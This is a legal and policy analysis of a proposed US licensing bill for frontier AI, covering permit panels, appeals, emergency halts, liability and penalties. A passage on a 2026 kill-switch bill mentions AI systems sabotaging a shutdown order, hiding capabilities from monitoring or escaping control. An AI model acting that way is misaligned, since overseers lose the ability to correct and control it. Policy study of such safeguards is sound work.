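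FAISA could bring gaming cards into the register by using the lower chip threshold, but millions of people who will never train a model would then have to file forms. The agency would probably do better to leave gaming cards out and rely on the training permit, which a high-concern system needs whatever hardware its developer uses. A group that trained such a system on home computers without a permit would still be breaking the law, but the agency would be less likely to find out before the model was finished. It would depend more on informants and on noticing the model when somebody used it.

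## How an application is decided and appealed

A developer applies for each permit separately, and the agency gives the application to a panel of three officials picked at random. The drafters called these officials "AI Judges", a title Mowshowitz wanted to change because the judges are supposed to be human. The Administrator appoints them, and private technical evaluators help them. The panel has 60 days to approve or refuse the application, and it can also attach conditions or ask for revisions. This account follows Mowshowitz's reading of sections 10 and 11.

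If the panel refuses an application, the developer can appeal to a second body, which *The Dawn of Regulation* calls the Artificial Intelligence Appeals Board. The board has fixed members and may consider issues "de novo" when it sees fit, deciding them afresh instead of only checking the panel's reasoning. After that, the developer can go to court.

Court review would probably help a developer less than any other stage. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* didn't change this, because it was about the meaning of statutes. Even if the developer won, the judge would usually send the application back to the agency for a new decision rather than grant the permit.

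The private evaluators would make up for some of the agency's lack of expertise. However, few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and most of them depend on the labs for access to the models. The group now called METR, for instance, tested early versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI gave it access. The agency should at least bar evaluators from advising on applications from their own recent clients.

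### From a benchmark score to a release

Suppose a fictional company, Northfield, is training a medium-concern model on 16,000 chips. The model scores 81% on a listed benchmark in a monthly test, which makes it high-concern.

| Day | Event | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Northfield stops training and reports the score | Duty under section 7 |
| 30 | It applies for hardware, training and weights permits | Assumption: a month to prepare |
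| 90 | Three panels approve the applications | 60-day limit; assumes that the agency takes all three at once and is on time |
| 120 | Northfield finishes training | Assumption: a month of training was left |
| 150 | It applies for a deployment permit | Assumption: a month of safety tests |
| 210 | A fourth panel approves deployment | 60-day limit; assumes that the agency is on time |

The decision periods take 120 days in total because the first three run in parallel. The deployment application must come later because that permit covers the final version of the model. If the agency decided the hardware, training and weights permits one after another, the four decisions would take 4 × 60 = 240 days and Northfield would release its model on day 330.

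Idle chips would cost Northfield about $770,000 a day, or about $69 million by day 90. If the first three decisions came one after another, the total would be about $160 million. These are upper limits, because Northfield could use the chips for other work while it waited.

On day 0 Northfield also has the weights of a high-concern model and no permit to possess them. Mowshowitz mentions no grace period, and the exemption for existing systems presumably covers only those that predate the law taking effect. Read strictly, the act would require Northfield to delete a model worth millions of dollars on the day it reported the score. The drafters can't have wanted to punish honest reporting this way. A temporary permit for any developer who reports promptly and keeps the weights secure would solve the problem.

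If a panel refused the training permit on day 90, Northfield could appeal to the board, but Mowshowitz gives no deadline for the board's decision. If Northfield took 30 days to file and the board took 60 to decide, a successful appeal would let training resume on day 180. A federal appeals court typically takes most of a year, by which time competitors would probably have released better models.

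The Trump administration's 2026 scheme is faster. According to Tech Policy Press, a June executive order called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. That is half the time the act allows for the deployment decision alone, but the scheme doesn't cover the earlier stages.

### If the agency misses the deadline

The drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to decide within 60 days. Mowshowitz thought they should have been "a little less blasé" about this, and cited the immigration system as an example of how badly it can go. He did not say what happens to a late application.

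Automatically approving applications that are not decided in time would be a bad rule, and so would automatically refusing them. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA had not objected in time, and Congress ended this automatic approval in 1962. The same rule for AI would let dangerous models through when the agency was busiest. Automatic refusal would let a President halt frontier development by leaving the judges' posts empty.

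A developer could sue, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. But a judge would probably be more patient if the statute allowed for delays. The act would be better if it allowed one extension of fixed length, with written reasons, and let the developer go straight to the appeals board when the extension ran out.

The number of applications matters more than how hard the judges work. Suppose that each judge spends 15 working days on an application and works 220 days a year. For N applications, the agency needs

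N × 3 × 15 / 220

judges. Ten developers seeking four permits each would make 40 applications, which about eight judges could handle. If the 80% trigger caught ordinary models and produced 1,000 applications, the agency would need about 205. The 60-day limit is therefore realistic only if the benchmarks are well chosen.

### Random panels

Random selection prevents a company from lobbying or befriending its judges in advance. It also protects a company the administration dislikes from a hand-picked panel. But Mowshowitz worried that randomness would be bad for both business and safety, and that having a random group grade developers was a poor way to get them to cooperate in the spirit of the rules.

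Judges who handle similar cases can differ enormously. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. Those judges sat alone, and panels of three should do better, but the improvement is small in close cases. If a share p of the judges would approve an application and the majority decides, a panel approves it with probability

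p² × (3 − 2p)

With p = 0.6, that is about 65%. Panels would give two identical applications different answers 46% of the time, compared with 48% for single judges. With p = 0.9, this would happen about 5% of the time with panels and 18% with single judges.

Resubmissions are a bigger problem, and Mowshowitz saw no easy way to handle them under a random system. A dangerous application that only 40% of judges would approve has a 35% chance of approval by one panel. If the developer can reapply and gets a new panel each time, the chance of at least one approval in three attempts is 73%. Jules Robins liked that disagreement under the act favours refusal, which may mean that one dissenting judge can block a permit. In that case, the chance over three attempts would be 18%. Sending resubmissions back to the panel that refused the original would reduce the risk further.

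The fixed appeals board could make decisions more consistent, as long as panels had to follow its earlier rulings. But if only refused developers appealed, the board would correct overly strict refusals and never review overly lenient approvals.

A commenter on the forum copy of Mowshowitz's review wanted technical experts to decide such matters, with judges ensuring that the process was fair, or else a mostly technical committee with a non-voting lawyer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing boards are similar. They usually have two technical experts and one lawyer, though the lawyer votes. Mowshowitz doesn't mention any qualifications for AI Judges, and a rule like this would suit them well.

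### Which mistakes the appeals correct

Mowshowitz's main objection was that the appeals guard against wrongly rejecting an application, when the worst mistake would be to let someone train or release a dangerous model. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst mistake they can make, but the bill also gives companies "multiple bites at the apple". He would have preferred easier requirements and fewer attempts to meet them.

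He is right about the direction of the effect. Suppose that panels and the board each wrongly approve 5% of dangerous applications and wrongly refuse 20% of safe ones, that their mistakes are independent, and that every refused developer appeals. The board then raises wrongful approvals from 5% to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%

and cuts wrongful refusals from 20% to 4%. For most licences that would be a good trade, but it is a poor one if a single wrongful approval could kill millions of people.

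However, this argument leaves out the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest. Robins praised the bill for giving a second official the legal standing to contest an agency head who isn't cautious enough. If the deputy could take every wrongful approval to the board, the board would hear all the dangerous applications, and the rate of wrongful approvals would return to the board's 5%. Safe applicants would still benefit, as long as the deputy didn't contest their approvals.

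Hardly anyone else could fill this role. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to looser rules on an abortion drug because the doctors who sued had not shown that the rules harmed them. A group that thought FAISA had approved a dangerous model would probably fail for the same reason. In a 1995 case about injured dock workers, the Court refused to let a Labor Department official challenge a decision by the department's own review board because the statute did not clearly allow it, so the act would need to give the deputy an express right to sue. Even then, a court might doubt that two officials who answer to the President have a genuine dispute.

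Robins also noted that confidentiality could stop the deputy, and listed this among the checks on power that he would rather not have. He doesn't explain how the limits work. Some secrecy is necessary, because an application may contain trade secrets or instructions for misusing the model. But the deputy needs to see the test results to decide which approvals to contest, and to show them to the board to prove a case. Closed hearings and sealed documents, which courts use routinely, would protect the secrets while letting the deputy use the evidence. The deputy would also need some protection from dismissal, since otherwise the Administrator would have little to fear from an objection.

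### What due process requires

Congress could remove some of the applicant's chances to be heard without violating the Constitution. Mark and Scher list the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law as three main sources of legal challenge to AI regulation. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take property without due process, and the Fifth applies the same rule to the federal government. But the Supreme Court noted in *Lyng v. Payne* (1986) that it had never held that people applying for a benefit have the same protection as those already receiving it. The act gives officials so much discretion that a developer who has only applied for a permit can hardly claim to be entitled to one.

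Northfield would have a stronger case, because it already owns a half-trained model. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process an owner is due by weighing the owner's interest, the risk of error and the government's interest. Northfield would probably be entitled to notice, reasons and a fair chance to respond. It would not be guaranteed a second hearing before the board, because the Supreme Court has held since 1894 that due process does not include a right to appeal, even in criminal cases.

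Court review would be harder to remove. It is still unsettled whether requiring a permit for an AI model restricts speech. If it does, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, requires a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. In 1990 the Supreme Court applied the same concern about delay to a Dallas licensing scheme that had no effective time limit. An agency that could miss its deadline for lack of staff would be vulnerable to the same challenge.

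Appeals can also limit abuse. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that even a vetting system created by Congress would need to give public reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. It contrasted this with the White House's approach, under which Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get export controls lifted. An appeal lets a company challenge a decision without going through the President's staff. The best compromise would keep the board but let it overturn a panel's decision only for a specific mistake, and give the deputy the same right to appeal as the company.

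### Who appoints the judges

The Constitution limits who may appoint federal officers, and two recent cases apply its rules to officials much like the AI Judges. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), an in-house judge chosen by staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission had barred an investment adviser from the industry for life. The Supreme Court held that such judges are officers, because they hold permanent posts and exercise significant authority, so the President, a court or the head of a department must appoint them. The adviser got a new hearing before a different judge.

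AI Judges would probably count as officers too, since they would decide whether a company may train or release a model. The act should pass this test because the Administrator appoints them, and in 2010 the Court treated a free-standing agency as a department for this purpose. But if Congress gave the licensing work to an existing agency inside a larger department, such as Commerce, the head of that department would have to appoint the judges.

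*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) is more of a threat. Panels of at least three patent judges could cancel a patent, and no superior in the executive branch could reverse them. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed the judges properly, but the Court held 5–4 that only a Senate-confirmed officer can make the executive branch's final decision. It therefore let the director of the patent office review the panels' decisions.

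The appeals board solves this problem only if the Senate confirms its members or a Senate-confirmed official can overrule them. Mowshowitz mentions neither in his account. Robins describes the deputy contesting the agency head, which suggests that the Administrator may have some say over permits. That would help. The same issue could arise under the FRONTIER Act of 2026. According to Rep. Trahan's office, an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would license independent evaluators under that act. The Secretary would need the power to overrule the Under Secretary's licensing decisions.

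A court would probably repair CAIP's bill as it repaired the patent law, by letting the Administrator review the board's decisions. That would satisfy the Constitution but undo much of the benefit of random panels, because a political appointee could still refuse a permit to a company the President disliked. Congress could limit the damage by requiring the Administrator to publish reasons for overruling the board and letting the company and the deputy challenge those reasons in court.

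## Emergency powers

Section 16 lets the government stop AI work at short notice, because the act's permits take months to process and would be too slow if, for example, a model had already started attacking hospital networks. The draft seems to contain two emergency powers. The Administrator, acting alone, can order a temporary halt. The President can also declare an AI emergency, which lasts longer and allows much wider measures. The Center for AI Policy's press release described the section as a power for the new agency to deal with "imminent AI threats".

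### How long a halt could last

Accounts of the bill differ on its time limits. In Reason, Chilson wrote that the Administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months "on his own authority". Green-Lowe replied that Chilson had inflated the figure and that the powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved them. Mowshowitz, who describes only the President's power, reads the bill as letting the President declare an emergency over an AI-related national security risk for up to a year, or longer with Congress's approval. None of the three quotes the clause that sets the period.

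Mowshowitz's figure is compatible with the other two because it concerns the President. Those two could both be in the draft if the Administrator's order could last up to six months but expired after two months without the President's approval. Chilson would then be right about the six-month maximum but wrong that the Administrator could impose it alone. I'm wary of treating either man's account as final.

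Green-Lowe ran the group that wrote the bill, and he named a specific condition, so his version deserves more weight on this point. But he was defending the bill, and in the same letter he called a short application form an exemption.

The difference would matter a great deal to a developer. A company renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour pays $4.8 million a day, or $288 million over 60 days and $864 million over 180. It could recover some of this by running older models on the chips, if the order allowed that. A halt would also let foreign competitors gain ground. If their training compute kept growing fourfold a year, then over a halt of m months their largest runs would grow by a factor of

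4^(m/12)

This comes to about 1.26 after two months, 2 after six and 4 after a year.

Agency heads already have some powers of this kind. On 13 March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. That order covered only one type of aircraft, so airlines could keep flying the rest of their fleets. But as Chilson describes it, the Administrator's power under the bill could stop every frontier developer because of a fault in one company's model. It would be safer to let the Administrator halt only the system or company that caused the alarm, and leave industry-wide orders to the President.

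CAIP's bill limits the President's power more strictly than general emergency law does, because an AI emergency would end after a year if Congress did nothing. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a President can renew an emergency every year by giving notice. Congress can end one early only by passing a joint resolution, which the President can veto. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it in 2025. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

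A President might get around this limit by letting an emergency lapse and declaring another the next day. Mowshowitz mentions no rule against it. The bill should require new facts for a second declaration, and the same rule should apply to the Administrator's orders.

### What the government could do

Mowshowitz lists six specific measures that a presidential declaration would allow. The examples in the right-hand column show how officials might use each one.

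| Measure | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Suspend permits | Take a model off the market during an investigation |
| Stop actions related to frontier AI | End one company's training run |
| Require safety precautions | Make a developer disconnect a system from the internet |
| Seize model weights | Remove the files before anyone can steal them |
| Limit access to hardware | Tell a cloud company to cut off a customer |
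| Issue a general moratorium | Halt frontier work at every company |

Some of these powers would work only early in a crisis. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, which fits on a cheap portable drive, so seizing the weights would help only if officials found every copy. Once a developer had published them, the government would have to rely on restricting the hardware needed to run the model.

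A final clause allows "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the Administrator "deems necessary" against an imminent major security risk. The word "deems" could limit judicial review. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the director of the CIA dismiss employees whenever he deemed it necessary or advisable. It held that judges could not review whether a dismissal met that standard, although they could still hear constitutional claims. A court might similarly refuse to review whether an emergency measure was necessary, but still decide whether it was consistent with the statutory scheme.

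Judges also tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it. Officials could probably use the clause to cut the power to a data centre, which resembles limiting access to hardware. They would find it much harder to use the clause to take permanent ownership of a company.

### Sending in federal officers

Chilson, who gives the fullest account of enforcement, wrote in Reason that once the President declared an emergency, the Administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software. Guards could enforce this by "physically removing any unauthorized persons from specified facilities" or by taking "full possession and control" of sites and equipment. The Administrator could also call on the FBI and the US Marshals and direct other federal officers. Anyone who defied an emergency order and failed to take steps within their power to comply would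 commit a felony.

A power to shut down a data centre is of little use if the government can't enter it, however alarming these phrases sound. The stronger complaint is about who approves the entry. When the Food and Drug Administration wants to seize a dangerous drug, the government normally files a case in federal court, and marshals take the goods under the court's authority. None of the published accounts describes a similar step in section 16.

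The Fourth Amendment would supply part of the missing check. Officials usually need a warrant to enter a business without consent, but not in a real emergency. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed firefighters to enter a burning building without a warrant and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause. Investigators who came back weeks later needed a warrant. By the same reasoning, federal officers could enter a data centre without a warrant to stop an attack in progress, but they would probably need a judge's approval to occupy it for months.

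Chilson also objected that the Administrator could demand evidence and compel testimony for speculative "proactive" investigations. This power has precedent in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the Supreme Court said that an agency can investigate merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. Companies can still challenge demands that are too vague or too broad. Unlike such demands, raids generally require a warrant.

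### What a President could already do

Mowshowitz said he was confused about which emergency powers exist in practice. The Institute for Law & AI partly answered this in a memo three months after the bill's launch. It identified the Defense Production Act, the Export Administration Regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as particularly promising for overseeing frontier AI, and concluded that a robust system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation.

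The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put defence orders ahead of other orders, allocate scarce materials and collect information from industry. President Biden used the power to collect information in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. The allocation power might let a President divert chips from a lab, but Congress designed the law to promote production, and it is poorly suited to stopping work. The original act also let the President requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

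IEEPA is better suited to stopping activity. After declaring an emergency, the President can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. But the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, so the law fits a Chinese company renting American chips much better than an American lab that has lost control of its own model. IEEPA also exempts the exchange of information and informational materials. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. It is an open question whether the exemption covers model weights.

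Under US export control regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. An order about exports can therefore determine which of a company's employees may work on a product.

### The export controls of June 2026

The government used this power against a frontier developer two years after CAIP published its bill. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary system of access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The Center for American Progress notes that the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

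Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the letter ordered the company to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* identifies the sender as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

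Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with safeguards added for public use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) says that the department cited reports that people could override those safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. If that time ran from the letter's arrival, it expired just before seven that evening. The order formally applied only to foreigners, but a company can hardly check every user's nationality that quickly, and the public lost access to both models.

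Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The government's motives were harder to judge because Anthropic was already in a legal battle with the Department of War. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes that dispute as partly about using the company's models for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. None of this proves that the cybersecurity concern was false, since a department can have a good reason to act against a company it also dislikes.

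The episode shows how much a President can do without section 16, but also the limits of the existing power. The order restricted who could use the models but, as described, did not stop Anthropic from training new ones or letting its American staff work on the old ones. If a system were dangerous inside the laboratory, limiting foreigners' access would do little good, whereas section 16 would let the President stop the training run.

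### Would the powers invite emergencies?

Chilson called the emergency powers "dictatorial". His case is easiest to defend on the conditions for declaring an emergency. In Mowshowitz's summary, the President needs only an AI-related national security risk, and almost any capable model poses some such risk. For instance, a model that writes good software can help a hacker. Mowshowitz quotes the catch-all clause, which contains the words "imminent" and "major", but he does not report them as conditions for declaring an emergency.

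A vague trigger for emergency powers also gives officials a reason to invoke them. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1952 that the Constitution's framers probably feared that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026) describes a modern version of this problem, in which an agency may cite national security to avoid closer scrutiny of its motives because courts defer widely to agencies on the subject. Courts sometimes object, as in 2019, when the Supreme Court found that the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived. But the paper finds no clear standard for cases where an agency cites national security and there are signs of pretext.

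A President might also wait too long to declare a real emergency, because a general moratorium could cause a stock market crash. That risk is probably the best argument for letting the Administrator act first. An official whose main job is to prevent disasters could stop a dangerous system while the President was still deciding, although a President who disagreed could dismiss the Administrator.

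Mowshowitz shared the worry that governments invent emergencies to break the law. He still supported the power because he thought it would be insane if the President could not shut down a frontier AI project in a real emergency. He argued that the government can already do this in practice, that doing it under another name would be worse, and that elections would provide democratic control. A commenter on his post imagined the government firing missiles into Google's data centres and arguing afterwards about whether it was legal.

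History supports the prediction that Presidents will act anyway. In April 1952 President Truman, without statutory authority, ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Jackson explained in his opinion in that case that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. Section 16 would therefore make some seizures lawful that a court might otherwise have stopped, though it would also put time limits on them.

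The argument has become stronger since 2024. The Trump administration disclaimed mandatory licensing and then found a way to withdraw two models within ten days. Export control law also has fewer checks than CAIP's proposal in some respects. It sets no one-year limit on such an order, and its 2018 statute exempts most decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

However, a new emergency law limits a President only if it replaces the old powers. If section 16 only added to them, a President who disliked its deadlines could send another export control letter. Congress tried to prevent this in 1978, when it made its new surveillance law and the existing wiretap statute the "exclusive means" for certain surveillance inside the country. After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush bypassed the required court orders anyway, claiming that other authority allowed it.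 An exclusivity clause would give a company a much better case in court, even though it would not restrain every President. Mowshowitz reports no such clause in CAIP's bill.

### Clearer triggers and compensation

A later bill shows how Congress could make the trigger more precise. Under the AI Kill Switch Act (2026), from the office of Rep. Lieu, the Secretary of Homeland Security must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, and any order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists the incidents that qualify, including unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage.

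Waiting for ten deaths would defeat much of the purpose of CAIP's bill, which is to prevent disasters. But the list also includes warning signs that officials could observe before anyone died: a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown order, hiding a capability from monitoring, or escaping control. CAIP could have let similar signs trigger the Administrator's orders and required stronger evidence for a general moratorium. The FRONTIER Act adds an outside source of evidence. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a licensed evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

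An emergency order could ruin a company that had done nothing wrong. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but it would not cover every loss. In 1951 the Supreme Court required the government to compensate a coal company whose mine the government had seized to prevent a wartime strike. In 1958 it denied compensation to gold mines that the government had ordered to close during the war, because officials had not taken possession of them. A developer whose data centre federal officers occupied would have a better claim than one that only had to stop work under a moratorium. If officers destroyed equipment to stop an immediate danger, the owner might also have no claim.

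The Center for AI Policy included provisions for compensating innocent parties in its 2025 rewrite. Neither Mowshowitz nor Chilson mentions the 2024 draft having any. Such payments would be fair, and they would also encourage cooperation, because a cloud company that expected the government to cover its losses would have less reason to delay switching off a customer's chips.

A company also needs a quick way to show that officials have made a mistake. Drug law allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services to suspend approval of a medicine immediately if it poses an imminent hazard, but the Secretary must then offer the manufacturer an expedited hearing. The same rule would suit section 16. Officials could stop a model they suspect is dangerous on Friday evening, and the developer could present its test results to a judge the following week.

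## Civil liability, criminal penalties and whistleblowers

Permits and emergency orders are meant to prevent harm. Section 14 of the bill covers who pays when harm happens anyway, section 15 sets penalties for people who break the rules, and section 17 protects employees who report problems. Mowshowitz gives the fullest account of the liability rules and the crimes, and Chilson, writing in Reason, describes several more offences and powers.

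Someone who sues an American company over an injury usually has to prove negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable precautions), that it failed to take those precautions, and that the failure caused the injury. Section 14 imposes a duty of care on AI developers by statute, so victims wouldn't have to argue that a developer owes this duty to people who never used its model. It also gives victims most of the other legal tools available under American law.

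| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer pays for the harm even if it was careful |
| Joint and several liability | Each responsible company owes the victim the full amount, and can then try to recover shares from the others |
| Private right of action | Victims can sue |
| Public right of action | The government can sue too |
| Punitive damages | An extra sum, on top of compensation, that punishes very bad conduct |
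| Bona fide error | An exception for honest mistakes |

It is odd to combine a duty of care with strict liability, because a strictly liable developer has to pay for harm even if it was careful. Mowshowitz does not explain when each standard applies under the bill. The Future of Life Institute suggested one way to combine them in its recommendations on the Senate's AI roadmap. Strict liability would apply to the most advanced general-purpose systems, and for less capable ones a court would presume negligence unless the developer proved otherwise.

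### Who pays for an accident

Suppose that Northfield, the fictional company from the permit example, gets its deployment permit and rents its model to Brightwater, a fictional start-up that sells an automated administrator for hospital computers. Brightwater's product locks staff out of patient records at 30 hospitals. Doctors treat people late or wrongly, some patients die, and the claims come to $200 million. Brightwater deserves most of the blame because it gave the software far too much access, but it has only $10 million, including insurance.

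Under ordinary negligence law, the result depends on whether the victims can prove that Northfield was careless too, and on the state, since some states make each careless company pay only its own share. The table assumes that a jury would set Northfield's share at 20% if it was careless.

| Rule | Northfield pays | Brightwater pays | Victims' unpaid losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, Northfield careful | $0 | $10 million | $190 million |
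| Negligence, Northfield careless, separate shares | $40 million | $10 million | $150 million |
| Negligence, Northfield careless, joint and several liability | $190 million | $10 million | $0 |
| CAIP's bill, Northfield careful or careless | $190 million | $10 million | $0 |

Under the bill, the victims could collect the whole $200 million from Northfield, which would then get back at most $10 million from Brightwater. If the culprit were a hacker abroad, Northfield would probably recover nothing.

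This is hard on Northfield, especially if it did nothing wrong. But somebody has to bear the $190 million, and the patients had no say. Northfield could have bought insurance, raised its prices or checked what Brightwater was building. However, this liability gives developers a reason to turn away small customers, or to demand contracts that make larger ones cover their losses. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void such contracts, but Mowshowitz mentions no similar rule in CAIP's bill.

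### Why a careful developer should pay

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of negligence in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. With B for the cost of the precaution, P for the reduction in the probability of an accident and L for the loss, that means

B < P × L

Suppose an extra round of tests would have cost Northfield $5 million and cut the chance of the hospital accident from 2% to 1%. The tests would have prevented 0.01 × $200 million = $2 million in harm on average, less than they cost, so Northfield was not negligent to skip them. The 2% risk still costs patients 0.02 × $200 million = $4 million on average, and under negligence law Northfield pays none of it.

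Under strict liability, Northfield would bear that $4 million. Northfield would still skip the tests, because they would cost $5 million and save only $2 million, but it would have to count the $4 million when deciding whether to release the model at all. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 that both rules give companies a reason to take worthwhile precautions, but only strict liability makes them consider whether the activity is worth the remaining risk. The Future of Life Institute made a similar case for strict liability, arguing that the most advanced systems pose risks nobody can anticipate, so reasonable care can't eliminate them.

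The argument weakens as the harm grows. Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50 million. On average, it would save money by skipping a $100 million precaution that would eliminate the danger.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, while the company could still pay. Section 14 allows punitive damages, but the Constitution limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be valid, and that punitive damages might be limited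 to the same amount as the compensation when the compensation is already large. On that basis, the hospital accident might cost Northfield another $200 million if it had behaved very badly, which is only a fifth of the average harm in the $100 billion example.

Mowshowitz supported civil liability in principle but thought CAIP had set it as high as it could go "within the range of sanity". He suspected this was too high, though he said he was not a legal expert. The hospital example supports his view on joint and several liability, which could make a blameless developer pay for a customer's mistakes. His case against strict liability is weaker, at least for the dangers that led CAIP to write the bill.

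### The defences that remain

The exception for bona fide error could undo much of this. Debt collection law has a similar exception for a collector who broke the rules by accident despite having procedures "reasonably adapted" to avoid the mistake. If courts read CAIP's exception the same way, Northfield could point to its testing programme and argue that the hospital accident was an honest mistake. The developer would then escape liability by proving it had been careful, which is close to negligence law with the burden of proof reversed.

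But the bill also bars developers from arguing in their defense that a model's misalignment was unforeseeable. A court should therefore read the exception narrowly, perhaps as covering a wrong figure on a form. Stating this in the bill would prevent years of litigation.

In ordinary negligence cases, a company generally doesn't have to guard against dangers that no reasonable person would have foreseen. AI models often behave in ways that their makers didn't expect, so a developer could benefit from understanding its model poorly. Mowshowitz had little sympathy for a developer who failed to foresee misalignment. The model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) also rejects the defence that a model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design".

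The bill also rules out open-source release as a defence. If Brightwater had downloaded Northfield's model for free, Northfield would owe the same $190 million. The European Union's 2024 directive on defective products, by contrast, exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption makes sense for a volunteer who writes a small program and earns nothing from it, but less for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a model and publishes the weights to win customers from its rivals. Strict liability would still burden open developers more, because they can't withdraw a model after the first accident.

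### What counts as a crime

Section 15 punishes two levels of crime, which Mowshowitz lists. Chilson describes the two offences at the bottom of the table.

| Conduct | State of mind | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an emergency order | Failure to take steps within one's power to comply | Felony, 10 to 25 years |
| Training after the agency refuses a permit | Presumably, knowledge of the refusal | Felony, 10 to 25 years |
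| Breaking the conditions of a permit | Knowledge | Felony, 10 to 25 years |
| Making false statements in an application | Knowledge | Felony, 10 to 25 years |
| Falsely claiming to intend safety precautions | Intent to deceive | Felony, 10 to 25 years |
| Using or improving a frontier model without a permit | Mowshowitz mentions none | Misdemeanour, 6 months to a year, plus fines |
| Failing to meet a requirement | Recklessness | Misdemeanour, 6 months to a year, plus fines |
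| Submitting an incomplete or misleading application | Knowledge | Misdemeanour, 6 months to a year, plus fines |
| Sabotaging a benchmark score | Intent to reduce official scrutiny | Misdemeanour, 6 months to a year, plus fines |
| Transferring a registered type of chip without the form | Chilson mentions none | Crime; Chilson gives no sentence |
| Refusing, as an agency employee, to perform duties under the act | Wilful and intentional | Crime; Chilson gives no sentence |

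In federal criminal law, people act knowingly if they know the relevant facts, even if they don't know the law. They act recklessly if they are aware of a serious risk and ignore it without good reason. Northfield's engineers would commit a felony if they connected a model to the internet knowing that its permit forbade this, and a misdemeanour if they suspected the connection was open and didn't bother to check.

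The prison terms may be less severe than they look, because "10 to 25 years" probably describes where the maximum sentence falls, not the range a judge must sentence within. Federal law sorts crimes into classes by their maximum sentence. A class C felony has a maximum of at least ten years but less than 25, and a class A misdemeanour has a maximum of more than six months and up to a year. Mowshowitz's two ranges match those bands exactly, so the drafters probably assigned each crime to a class. When a statute names only the class, the maximum for a class C felony is 12 years, and there is no minimum. A judge could then give probation to a junior engineer who broke a permit condition under pressure from a manager.

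Twelve years is still a heavy maximum sentence. Lying to a federal agency normally carries up to five years, while breaking export control law carries up to 20. Mowshowitz guessed that the penalties were fine, because prosecutors would have to prove someone knowingly broke the rules or openly defied them. He agreed that an engineer who disregarded a permit's conditions often wouldn't deserve a decade in prison, and hoped prosecutors would go after people higher up.

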